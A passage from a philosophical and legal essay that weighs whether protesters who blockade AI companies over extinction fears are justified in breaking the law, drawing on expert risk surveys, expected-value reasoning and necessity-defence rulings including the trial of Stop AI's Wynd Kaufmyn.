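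Individuals can't entirely avoid deciding for themselves when to obey, though Singer may seem to abandon the duty by letting them. Even someone who obeys a terrible law has decided that it isn't terrible enough to disobey. But Singer can't offer other people a way to tell who has decided well. They see activists blocking two different doors, each group sure that its own cause justifies an exception.

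The AI protesters differ from Leber and Lee in what people dispute about their causes. Everyone roughly agreed on how many abortions and animal experiments there were, but disagreed about how much they mattered. Nearly everyone agrees that killing all of humanity would be terrible, but people disagree about whether AI will do it. A majority that lets AI companies continue also differs from one that votes for genocide, because it expects to live and does not want people dead.

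So the exception covers extinction only if a risk can be as bad as an evil that is certain to happen. Singer would probably say it can. A 5 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people means an average loss of 400 million, far more than any genocide has killed. He also asks why there has been so little civil disobedience over climate change, given the disaster that is likely if emissions don't fall. But he says the climate protesters have good evidence that time is running out, and he allows extreme means only if they are likely to work. The AI protesters therefore need evidence that their blockades are likely to work, as well as evidence of the danger.

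### Does the danger remove the decision's authority or only outweigh it?

Christiano holds that a decision loses its authority only if it violates public equality, and that other reasons can at most outweigh that authority. A danger that everyone shares doesn't seem to violate public equality. A fire would kill Leila and the nine residents who voted for Max, so their vote doesn't treat her as less than an equal.

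The protesters could reply that nobody may gamble with other people's lives. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of doing that, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has compared the current path of AI development to Russian roulette. A man who spins the cylinder of a revolver and fires it at his sleeping neighbour violates the neighbour's rights even if the chamber is empty, and doing the same to himself afterwards does not excuse him. If exposing people to a risk of death without their consent violates a basic right, perhaps a law that allows it has no authority.

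A decision can violate public equality without singling anyone out, so it also isn't enough to answer that everyone runs the same risk. If a legislature banned free speech for all citizens, everyone would lose the same right, yet Christiano would say the ban had no authority.

But a right against risk is hard to fit into Christiano's short list of rights. He might add a right not to be killed, since the dead can't use any of the others. A right not to be put at risk is much less clear, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. If that violated their rights, nobody could drive. The right would have to cover only risks that are too large or too poorly justified. People disagree about which risks those are, and Christiano doesn't want a law's authority to depend on such disputes.

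His method of comparing people in pairs doesn't settle the matter either. One woman's interest in staying alive easily outweighs another's interest in better software, however many people want it. But some people are dying of diseases they hope AI will cure, and their interest in living is as strong as hers.

The protesters might have a stronger argument if they pointed to profits. If Max sells the batteries and keeps the money, all ten residents run the risk and only he gains. That is visibly unequal, but democracies often let some people profit from risks that others share. The obvious remedy would also be to make Max share the money, which wouldn't satisfy a protester who fears extinction.

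The protesters could also borrow from Ten, who thinks a decision loses its authority if any group's interests fall too low. Extinction would leave everybody below any threshold. But a threshold for results doesn't settle how likely a bad result has to be, so the protesters would again have to show that the risk was too great. If the risk became as obvious to everyone as a ban on free speech, they might be able to argue that the decision lacked authority. At present, their better argument is that the danger outweighs that authority.

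### What do experts think the risk is?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the field's future four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered, giving a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates.

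Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a newer survey, from December 2024, with a median estimate of 10 per cent. A quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less, and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) probably had this survey in mind when he said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that a typical estimate of the chance that AI "kills us all" is about 10 per cent. If so, he slightly overstated the result, because the survey's question included disempowerment, which could also mean that people survive but lose control of their future.

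Some researchers distrust these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed a "doomer" point of view. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that critics have misunderstood the method and underrate how robust it is. But if people like Dietterich decline to take part, the surveys could overestimate the risk.

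In early October 2026, Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful models down, but only 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Extinction is presumably less likely, since most disasters on that scale would leave survivors.

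A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction from AI, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

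The most prominent warnings came in September 2026. As Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome.

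Some prominent experts disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks a few people controlling AI is a bigger danger than AI taking over. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove or disprove the prediction. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could easily make a virus that kills everyone, since even a good design can fail at many stages of manufacture.

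Khlaaf's objection is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a measurement, in the way that a road's accident rate is one. It counts equally against people who are sure the risk is zero. Xing's objection makes one route to extinction less likely, but others remain possible. A protester who puts the risk at 5 or 10 per cent is well within the range of expert opinion, though very few experts put it as high as 99 per cent.

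### How much can one blockade change?

A protester also has to ask how much difference she can make. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that one blockade cuts that risk by one part in a billion. The risk falls from 5 per cent to 4.999999995 per cent, and the expected gain in lives is

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.4.$$

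Few people would object to somebody blocking a door for two hours if it gave a stranger a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Five such blockades would save two lives on average, so each afternoon's trespass would do a lot of good.

The figure of one part in a billion is invented, but it is easy to see what it could mean. A blockade would have that effect if it had a one in a million chance of bringing about a law, and the law removed a thousandth of the danger. Other assumptions give very different results:

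| Risk of extinction | Blockade cuts it by one part in a trillion | By one part in a billion | By one part in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00008 lives | 0.08 lives | 80 lives |
| 5% | 0.0004 lives | 0.4 lives | 400 lives |
| 50% | 0.004 lives | 4 lives | 4,000 lives |

Doubling either the risk or the blockade's effect doubles the gain. People know even less about the effect than about the risk, though they argue much more about the risk. In the December 2024 survey, the middle half of researchers' estimates of the risk ranged from 1 to 25 per cent, a factor of 25. Nobody has a comparable estimate of a blockade's effect, and the columns of the table differ by a factor of a million.

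Past protests don't narrow this down much. Singer describes how 2,500 climate activists surrounded a coal-fired power plant in Washington in 2009 and shut it down for a few hours. He says the protest had no noticeable effect on American climate policy, although news came in the days beforehand that the plant would switch to gas. But the Franklin river blockade made the dam a major issue in a national election. Leber claimed that Operation Rescue's protests had led at least 421 women to change their minds about abortion between 1987 and 1989. If he was right about that, and about abortion, his group saved 421 lives. If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, a blockade of OpenAI would have to cut that risk by about one part in a million to save as many lives in expectation. So this calculation might support blockades by people who think abortion is murder more than blockades by people who fear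 extinction.

### What if it backfires?

The argument so far leaves out the harm a blockade could do. It might make AI researchers hostile to safety work, or lead the public to dismiss the danger as something only cranks worry about. Singer says people who break the law must consider whether they will fail and provoke a reaction that undermines other people's efforts. His example is violence against scientists who experiment on animals, which lets defenders of the experiments call all their critics terrorists.

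Suppose the protester thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her blockade cuts the risk by one part in a billion, and a 40 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected gain falls from 0.4 lives to 0.08. If a backfire would do twice as much harm as a success would do good, the result is

$$0.4 \times (0.6 - 2 \times 0.4) = -0.08.$$

She would be more likely to help than to harm, but should still expect to cause more deaths than she prevents. If the risk of extinction were 50 per cent instead of 5, she should expect to cause a net 0.8 deaths rather than 0.08. A greater danger makes a helpful act more valuable but also makes a harmful one worse, so it can't be a reason to blockade until she has reason to think the blockade helps on balance. The same is true if she counts future generations. Adding a trillion people who might one day be born would raise the original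 0.4 lives to about 50, but would make a backfire worse by the same factor.

She should also compare the blockade with what she could do legally, rather than with doing nothing. If a lawful protest on the pavement outside OpenAI would have achieved 90% as much, breaking the law added only the other 10%, or 0.04 lives on the original assumptions. That extra benefit alone has to outweigh the duty to obey.

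The arithmetic doesn't rule out violence either. If someone believed that an attack would have a larger effect than a sit-in, the same calculation would seem to justify the attack. Singer replies that violence is certain to do harm, that its benefits are hardly ever certain, and that people who get used to violence are unlikely to build a better society. Those are good reasons, but they also show that we shouldn't decide what anyone may do just by multiplying a large number of lives by a guess.

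### Whose estimate counts?

Leila's housemates heard her estimate of the danger and didn't accept it. If she now stops Max because a fire is likely, a proceduralist can object that the likelihood of a fire was one of the things they disagreed about. By acting on her own estimate, she claims the authority to overrule a decision the ten of them made together. Turning her opinion into an expected value doesn't help, because other people can do the same. Somebody who expects AI to cure cancer could calculate that each day's delay causes thousands of deaths and blockade the office of a senator who wants a ban.

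Ordinary citizens may disagree less about the danger than about how to respond. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found a year later that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People answer such questions quickly, and other polls suggest more support for a ban. But if these two polls are roughly right, many Americans share the protesters' fear but not their aim of stopping AI development. That would make it harder for the protesters to argue that the majority simply hasn't understood the danger.

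The proceduralist's reply is weakest when waiting would remove any chance of correcting a mistake. Suppose Max plans to charge forty batteries at once on Wednesday night, and Leila has asked a fire officer to inspect them on Friday, when the house will vote again. If she keeps Max away from the batteries until Friday and is wrong, he loses two days, but if she lets him go ahead and is right, nobody will be alive to vote. By stopping him she acts on her own estimate, but the house can still overrule her on Friday. Singer describes a real loss of this kind. Before the Franklin blockade, conservationists used orthodox political methods to try to save Lake Pedder in Tasmania, but they failed and a dam flooded the lake. Singer thinks the existence of lawful channels gives people a reason to try them before breaking the law, but that reason depends on there still being something left to save, and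 if AI kills everyone, there will be no later majority to reverse the decision.

This argument justifies only actions that cause real delay, and only until the others can decide. Losing his batteries for two days would delay Max, but blocking a company's front door for two hours would hardly delay it if its computers are somewhere else. The argument also requires a real deadline. Protesters who announce a new last chance every few months are no longer keeping the question open for everyone else, because they never intend to let the others decide.

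### The argument among people who fear AI

Many people who worry about extinction belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or read its members' writing. Some of them called for lawbreaking early on. After an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the post *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* urged effective altruists to copy the British climate movement. It listed tactics from pickets and strikes to roadblocks, occupations and sabotage of computing equipment. It argued that disruption would force governments to consider a moratorium, and that AI companies were fewer than oil companies and perhaps less powerful.

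One reply was that this was a case of the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take a risky step alone, whether anyone takes it depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. Suppose 20 groups consider blockading OpenAI, the blockade would do slight harm, and each group has a one in ten chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If every group follows its own judgement, the chance that at least one goes ahead is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. If they act only when most of them agree, the chance is less than one in a million. This assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but activists who read the same websites don't. Something like the curse did happen when Stop AI's founders broke with PauseAI over illegal protest, though that doesn't show who was right. A group that always waits for a majority will also miss some good ideas.

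The same commenter thought climate protesters had an easier case, because experts widely agree that carbon dioxide is harmful and even a clumsy climate policy usually cuts emissions somewhat. A clumsy AI policy might not reduce the danger at all. The reply was that the risk of a clumsy policy is a reason to demand a competent one, and that people can want a moratorium without expecting extinction.

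In 2026, effective altruists argued more fully about lawbreaking after activists forced their way into Ridglan Farms, which sells beagles and experiments on them, and took some of the dogs. Critics of the break-in who also thought the dogs were treated terribly made two arguments that apply to AI.

One argument for obeying the law appeals to moral uncertainty. Someone may be fairly sure that only results matter and still think she could be wrong. If there is a reasonable chance that breaking a democratic law wrongs her fellow citizens, she should give that some weight. This argument is strong against acts that have a small or doubtful benefit, as most blockades do. It is weaker against someone who thinks she is saving millions of lives, because she can give the duty some weight and still find the lives more important.

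The critics' second argument was that people do better with a firm rule against breaking the law in a democracy than by judging each case. They said such a rule would have prevented the movement's worst scandal, the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, without preventing its successes in global health and animal welfare. But the fraud was secret and took other people's money, so a rule against lying and stealing would have prevented it just as well. Their historical argument is better. They said that the clearest successes of illegal protest came from people whom the law shut out of politics, and that permission for such people to break the law ends once they can vote. Permission for anyone who believes that some irreparable harm is under way has no such limit.

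Defenders of the break-in replied that most people have jobs and don't want to go to prison, so a few protests won't turn into thousands. Some compared the penalty to a tax on pollution, which people may fairly decide to pay. The comparison is weak because a tax raises money that can help others, while a prison cell costs money and helps nobody. The penalty for blockading AI companies is also often light, sometimes only a citation.

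A defender of the dogs also asked what the critics would want if they were in the cages. The AI protesters can fairly ask the same question on behalf of everyone who might die. But opening a cage certainly frees the dog inside, while nobody can see whether a sit-in has made extinction less likely. A protester who has misjudged her blockade's effect will probably never find out, which is a good reason for her to trust her own exceptions to the duty less than she would like.

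## How have courts treated the argument?

Leila decides for herself whether the batteries are dangerous enough to justify sitting on the stairs, but a protester who pleads necessity lets a judge, and perhaps a jury, check her decision. If they accept the defence, the trespass version of the objection loses most of its force, because the protester acted within an exception the law already contains.

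The defence works best in uncontroversial cases. If a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, hardly anyone thinks he should have frozen on the porch out of respect for property. California judges explain the defence to jurors in a standard instruction, which Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program's *DxE Amicus Brief* quotes in part. The defendant has to prove that six things are more likely true than not:

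1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. She didn't create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She believed that she had to do it to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed the same.
6. She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Singer says people must decide for themselves when an evil outweighs the duty to obey. In court, a protester's own estimate isn't enough, because jurors ask what a reasonable person would have believed. But she can be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. For example, a hiker who breaks the law to save himself is innocent even if rescuers were a minute away, provided he had no reason to expect them.

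The emergency requirement resembles the case in which Max plans to charge forty batteries before the house can vote again. People may act alone when there is no time for anyone else to decide. Kaufmyn feared extinction within one to three years, but Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, so voters might have had time to act first. This leads to the requirement closest to the duty to obey, that she had no adequate legal alternative.

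### Is there always a lawful alternative?

In December 1989, about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted that American tax money should stay out of El Salvador, and splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet. Police arrested those who wouldn't leave. Three of those arrested, including Gregory Schoon, said they had acted out of necessity, to prevent killings in El Salvador. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court held that necessity is never a defence to indirect disobedience, though it could have ruled only that these three hadn't proved their case.

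The court gave reasons that closely follow the argument for a duty to obey:

- The existence of a lawful government policy isn't a harm that a court can recognise. The protesters hadn't claimed that the policy was unconstitutional, that the government had adopted it improperly, or that anyone had systematically shut them out of the democratic process.
- Obstructing a tax office would not by itself save anyone in El Salvador, because Congress would first have to change its mind.
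- People can always petition Congress, and this counts as a legal alternative however unlikely it is to succeed.

Christiano could accept most of the first reason, since he also thinks a decision keeps its authority unless it denies people's equal standing. The last reason is much harsher than anything Singer or Rawls proposes. Rawls thought protesters should appeal to the majority in good faith before breaking the law, but he didn't think they had to keep appealing forever. Under *Schoon*, protesters who had written to Congress every day for ten years would still have a lawful alternative. Calling that an alternative stretches the word. The hiker could shout for help, but nobody would call that an adequate alternative to the cabin if the nearest person was twenty miles away.

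*Schoon* doesn't settle Stop AI's case. California state courts don't have to follow it, and it concerned a government policy rather than a company's project. The court also didn't rule out a necessity defense for direct disobedience, which it said includes stepping in to prevent a particular harm.

The necessity defence suits civil disobedience badly. A blockade that aims to persuade the public is easier to defend on Singer's argument, because it leaves the decision to the majority. But for the same reason it prevents nothing until the majority acts, so a judge will say that it didn't avert the harm. A blockade that stopped a dangerous training run would have a better claim to necessity, but it would also take the decision away from everyone else.

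### When legislators have already weighed the harm

Some courts refuse the necessity defence when legislators have already decided what to do about the harm in question. In *People v. Youngblood*, a 2001 California case summarised by LexPlug, a woman kept 92 cats in a 7.5-by-11-foot trailer. She said she was saving them from being put down, but the court held that she couldn't plead necessity, because the state had a comprehensive set of laws on stray animals and she had acted against the policy behind them.

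The US Supreme Court took a similar view that year in a case about a cooperative that supplied marijuana to patients. It said a necessity defense can't succeed where the legislature has made its own "determination of values". Congress had already decided that marijuana had no accepted medical use, so the cooperative couldn't ask a court to decide again.

This is the legal form of the AI version of the objection, and it has the same weakness. A prosecutor would have to show that legislators had weighed the risk of extinction and decided to let companies take it. That would be hard to show even now, and it would have been harder when Kaufmyn sat down at OpenAI's doors, because California hadn't yet passed its law on the largest AI developers.

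### The prosecution of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI wanted to argue necessity in court from the start. In a notice, it said it expected Kirchner and Reichstadter to stand trial in January 2025 for three blockades in 2024, on a road on 12 September and at an OpenAI entrance on 24 September and 21 October. That trial seems not to have gone ahead as planned, because Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, in June 2026.

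Kaufmyn, Kirchner and Reichstadter had been co-defendants. According to KQED (2025), all three readily admitted that they had stopped OpenAI's business, and said they were going to court to raise awareness. Stop AI predicted that, for the first time, a jury of ordinary people would have to consider whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. But Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Reports of the June trial mention only Kaufmyn as a defendant.

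The defence wanted Sam Altman to testify, and in November 2025 a member of its team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. Reichstadter said Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena, and a judge did so in December. As the trial opened, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her lawyers hoped to issue it again, but the reports of the trial don't mention any testimony from Altman.

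She faced four misdemeanour charges, which the San Francisco District Attorney lists as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The section of California's penal code behind the last charge also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police tell them to leave, and nobody has suggested that the people in front of OpenAI's doors rioted.

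The police had offered to let the protest continue on the pavement. That offer probably hurt Kaufmyn's case more than any other fact, because it gave her a lawful way to protest a few feet away.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who has warned about the dangers of AI for years, testified for the defence. He later said that Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", and that letting private companies create such risks for private gain was less reasonable than what she did. The jury convicted her on all four counts. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That overstates the verdict, because none of the four minor offences required jurors to find that a chain on a closed office had endangered the public.

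Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). The First Amendment protects free speech, and the law on interfering with a business exempts constitutionally protected activities, which may explain the ruling. News reports in August still listed that charge among her convictions, but if Mishaan is right, three convictions remained.

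Kaufmyn could have gone to jail for up to a year. Begert sentenced her to 14 days, starting on 14 August, and she expected to serve seven. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026), she said she was protesting because AI might eventually kill everyone, but also because of surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the war in Gaza. Many people share these other worries, but putting a chain on OpenAI's doors is even less likely to address them than to prevent extinction. She had also begun to protest at City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor could have used that remark to argue that she had a lawful alternative, though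 San Francisco's supervisors can't do much about a danger to the whole world.

Mishaan planned to challenge the order to stay away from OpenAI. There seem to be no reports of an appeal against the conviction itself, or of charges against the four people police arrested outside Anthropic in November 2026. The police gave the four citations, which usually require a person to appear in court later, so prosecutors may still charge them.

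### Did the jury consider necessity?

IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) says that Kaufmyn argued her actions were necessary and that the jury rejected the argument. That may be true, but the public reports don't establish it. When the trial opened, her lawyer planned to ask for a necessity defence, and the judge hadn't yet allowed it. Neither the district attorney's announcement, CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions the defence.

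Russell's testimony suggests that the jurors heard something about the danger. Judges who refuse the necessity defence often exclude such evidence. The Canary reports that in an English trial of Just Stop Oil members, the judge withdrew the defence and the jury heard no scientific experts. But Begert could have refused the defence and still admitted Russell's evidence for another purpose, such as showing what Kaufmyn intended. Kaufmyn had guessed that the trial would last about ten days if he allowed the defence and less if he didn't. Prosecutors announced the verdict about a week after the trial opened, which is weak evidence that he didn't allow it.

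What the verdict shows depends on whether the jurors were allowed to consider necessity. If they were, they must have thought the defendant failed to prove at least one of the six requirements, but nobody outside the jury room knows which. They might have believed everything Russell said and still thought she could have protested from the pavement instead. If the judge kept the defence from them, they never answered the question Stop AI had gone to court to ask.

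A recent ruling would have made the defence hard to win. On 30 April 2026 the appeals court whose district includes San Francisco decided the case of Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer who co-founded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere. He and hundreds of other protesters had gone to an egg farm and a duck farm in 2018 and 2019, according to Daily Journal (2026). *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (Duane Morris, 2026) reports that the court upheld his conviction for refusing to leave private property and rejected necessity as a matter of law, which means the judges thought there was nothing for a jury to decide.

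The court reversed two of Hsiung's other convictions, including one for trespassing with intent to interfere with a lawful business, which was also one of Kaufmyn's charges. According to Local News Matters (2026), it did so because the trial court had wrongly limited his evidence for a mistake-of-law defence. A protester who honestly misunderstands the law isn't knowingly defying anyone's decision, so the objection from democracy hardly applies to her. But this defence is awkward for people who practise civil disobedience, because they usually know they are breaking the law and want others to know it too.

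Another San Francisco jury was harder to convince that summer. Seven people were tried for stopping their cars across the Golden Gate Bridge for about four hours in April 2024 to protest American support for Israel. Two of them testified that they believed necessity justified the blockade, according to Local News Matters. American Community Media's *‘Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent’* (2026) reports that on 2 July the jury convicted all seven of false imprisonment, unlawful assembly and obstructing a thoroughfare. The jury split on a felony conspiracy charge, and 11 of the 12 jurors voted to acquit on a charge of trespassing to interfere with a business.

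Those 11 votes don't show that the jurors accepted the necessity defence, which would presumably have excused the false imprisonment too. They may just have thought the business charge didn't suit a bridge blockade. Still, the bridge protesters trapped drivers for hours, and their jury didn't convict them of the offence that Kaufmyn was convicted of for blocking the doors of an empty office. That difference is a reason not to treat either verdict as the public's opinion of blockades.

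### What judges say about obeying the law in a democracy

English judges have been more willing to explain why protesters should obey. In *R v Jones* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of people who had broken into military bases shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Some had damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers at an airfield. They relied on a law that lets people use reasonable force to prevent a crime, arguing that the war itself was a crime.

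The judges held that aggressive war, though a crime in international law, wasn't one in English law. Lord Bingham called it an important democratic principle that Parliament, not the government or the judges, decides what is criminal. A court could give the same reply to the protester who called Anthropic's headquarters a "crime scene". She may think that building AI systems like Anthropic's should be a crime, but no legislature has made it one.

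Lord Hoffmann went further, saying that people who can't get the authorities to act must use democratic methods to persuade them, and that "the law will not tolerate vigilantes". If they think the courts have got the law wrong, they should campaign for Parliament to change it. His position is close to Waldron's argument, applied to disagreements about what the law already forbids.

But Hoffmann also said that civil disobedience has a long and honourable history in Britain, and that people who practise it, such as the suffragettes, are sometimes later seen to have been right. He described a kind of bargain in which protesters keep a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, while the police and prosecutors show restraint and the courts take the protesters' motives into account. He complained that protesters had begun to use their trials to carry on the protest. Kaufmyn kept most of this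 bargain, since she went to jail willingly and her blockade did little damage. But she and her co-defendants also did what Hoffmann complained about when they pleaded not guilty to acts they admitted, so that a jury would hear about AI.

In 2020 Lord Justice Leggatt stated the proceduralist view plainly in a case about anti-fracking protesters who had broken an injunction. He thought lenient sentences could help protesters see why, in a democratic society, it is "the duty of responsible citizens to obey the law", even when the law goes against their moral convictions.

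Leggatt didn't argue for this duty and didn't need to, because a judge has to apply the law whether or not anyone has a moral duty to obey it. A conviction therefore can't show that Singer was right and Simmons wrong. A judge who agreed with Simmons could have passed the same sentence on Kaufmyn. Like Estlund's parking warden, the court may have the right to penalize someone who did nothing morally wrong. An acquittal doesn't settle the question either, because a protester may get off on a technicality unrelated to her cause.

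The judgments are still useful because judges need rules that work for people with opposite beliefs. American courts almost always refused the necessity defence to people who blockaded abortion clinics, because abortion was legal. A judge who accepted it from Stop AI would have to explain the difference without just assuming that the protesters are right about AI, whereas Singer can simply say that Operation Rescue was wrong about abortion.

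Courts do consider conscience at sentencing. In *R v Hallam*, the Court of Appeal reviewed the sentences of 16 environmental protesters in March 2025. Five of them had organised protests on the motorway around London, where people climbed overhead gantries on four days in November 2022 and delayed many drivers. The trial judge had sentenced Roger Hallam to five years in prison and the other four organisers to four years each. The appeal judges cut Hallam's sentence to four years and the other organisers' sentences to between two and a half and three years. They also took two months off one climber's sentence and dismissed the other ten appeals.

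The court held that conscientious motives can make a protester less blameworthy, but that they count for less the more disproportionate her actions are. This roughly fits a pro tanto duty to obey that weighs more heavily against bigger disruptions. It also implies that the judges thought the protesters had done wrong for decent reasons. The court didn't go as far as Lefkowitz, who would say that some protesters have a right to disobey and that the state should penalize them without blaming them.

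Courts also judge one offence at a time. In *R v Daniel Knorr and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), the judge refused to sentence a group of Just Stop Oil members as part of a much wider conspiracy, and considered only what they had planned between 30 June and 6 August 2024. That is fair to the defendants, who shouldn't go to prison for what other people did. But it makes it hard for a court to address the worry that many small blockades, each by different people, could together coerce a company or a country.

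### Climate protesters who won

A few climate protesters have won in court by arguing necessity. In March 2018 a Boston judge, Mary Ann Driscoll, found 13 people who had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline not responsible by reason of necessity. Prosecutors had reduced the charges to civil infractions, so the protesters no longer risked a criminal record and no jury heard the case. Two years later a Swiss judge acquitted 12 activists who had played tennis in a branch of Credit Suisse to protest against its investments in fossil fuels, but an appeal court reversed the decision within months.

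The most important success came in 2021, when the Supreme Court of Washington state ruled that George Taylor could put necessity to a jury. Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had blocked a railway line in Spokane that carried coal and oil. The court held that a legal alternative has to be a reasonable one, and that someone who has tried it repeatedly without success may be able to show that it isn't. This is much closer to Rawls than to *Schoon*, and it seems the better rule, since it leaves the word "alternative" with some meaning. Stop AI would still have difficulty satisfying it, because the group began in 2024 and was blocking an entrance by September of that year, though its founders could point to their earlier lawful campaigning with PauseAI.

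Juries sometimes acquit on other grounds. In 2008 an English jury cleared six Greenpeace activists over damage to the Kingsnorth coal-fired power station, where they had painted the prime minister's first name on the chimney. The activists relied on a law that excuses people who damage property to protect other property, and the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them, much as Russell did for Kaufmyn. They had been trying to shut the station down, and burning less coal reduces emissions immediately, so they could claim a much more direct effect on the danger than protesters who chain an AI company's doors can.

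English judges have since become much more willing to withdraw such defences, but they can't make a jury convict. Real Media describes the trial of six health workers accused of causing £200,000 of damage in a climate protest in July 2022. The judge withdrew all their legal defences, and after two days the jurors still couldn't agree on a verdict. The prosecution asked for a retrial.

Even if the jury had acquitted Kaufmyn, Stop AI would not have been free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances, which the organiser of its October 2024 sit-in hoped a court win would allow. A jury's acquittal sets no precedent, so the police could have arrested her for blocking the same doors again, and another jury could have convicted her.
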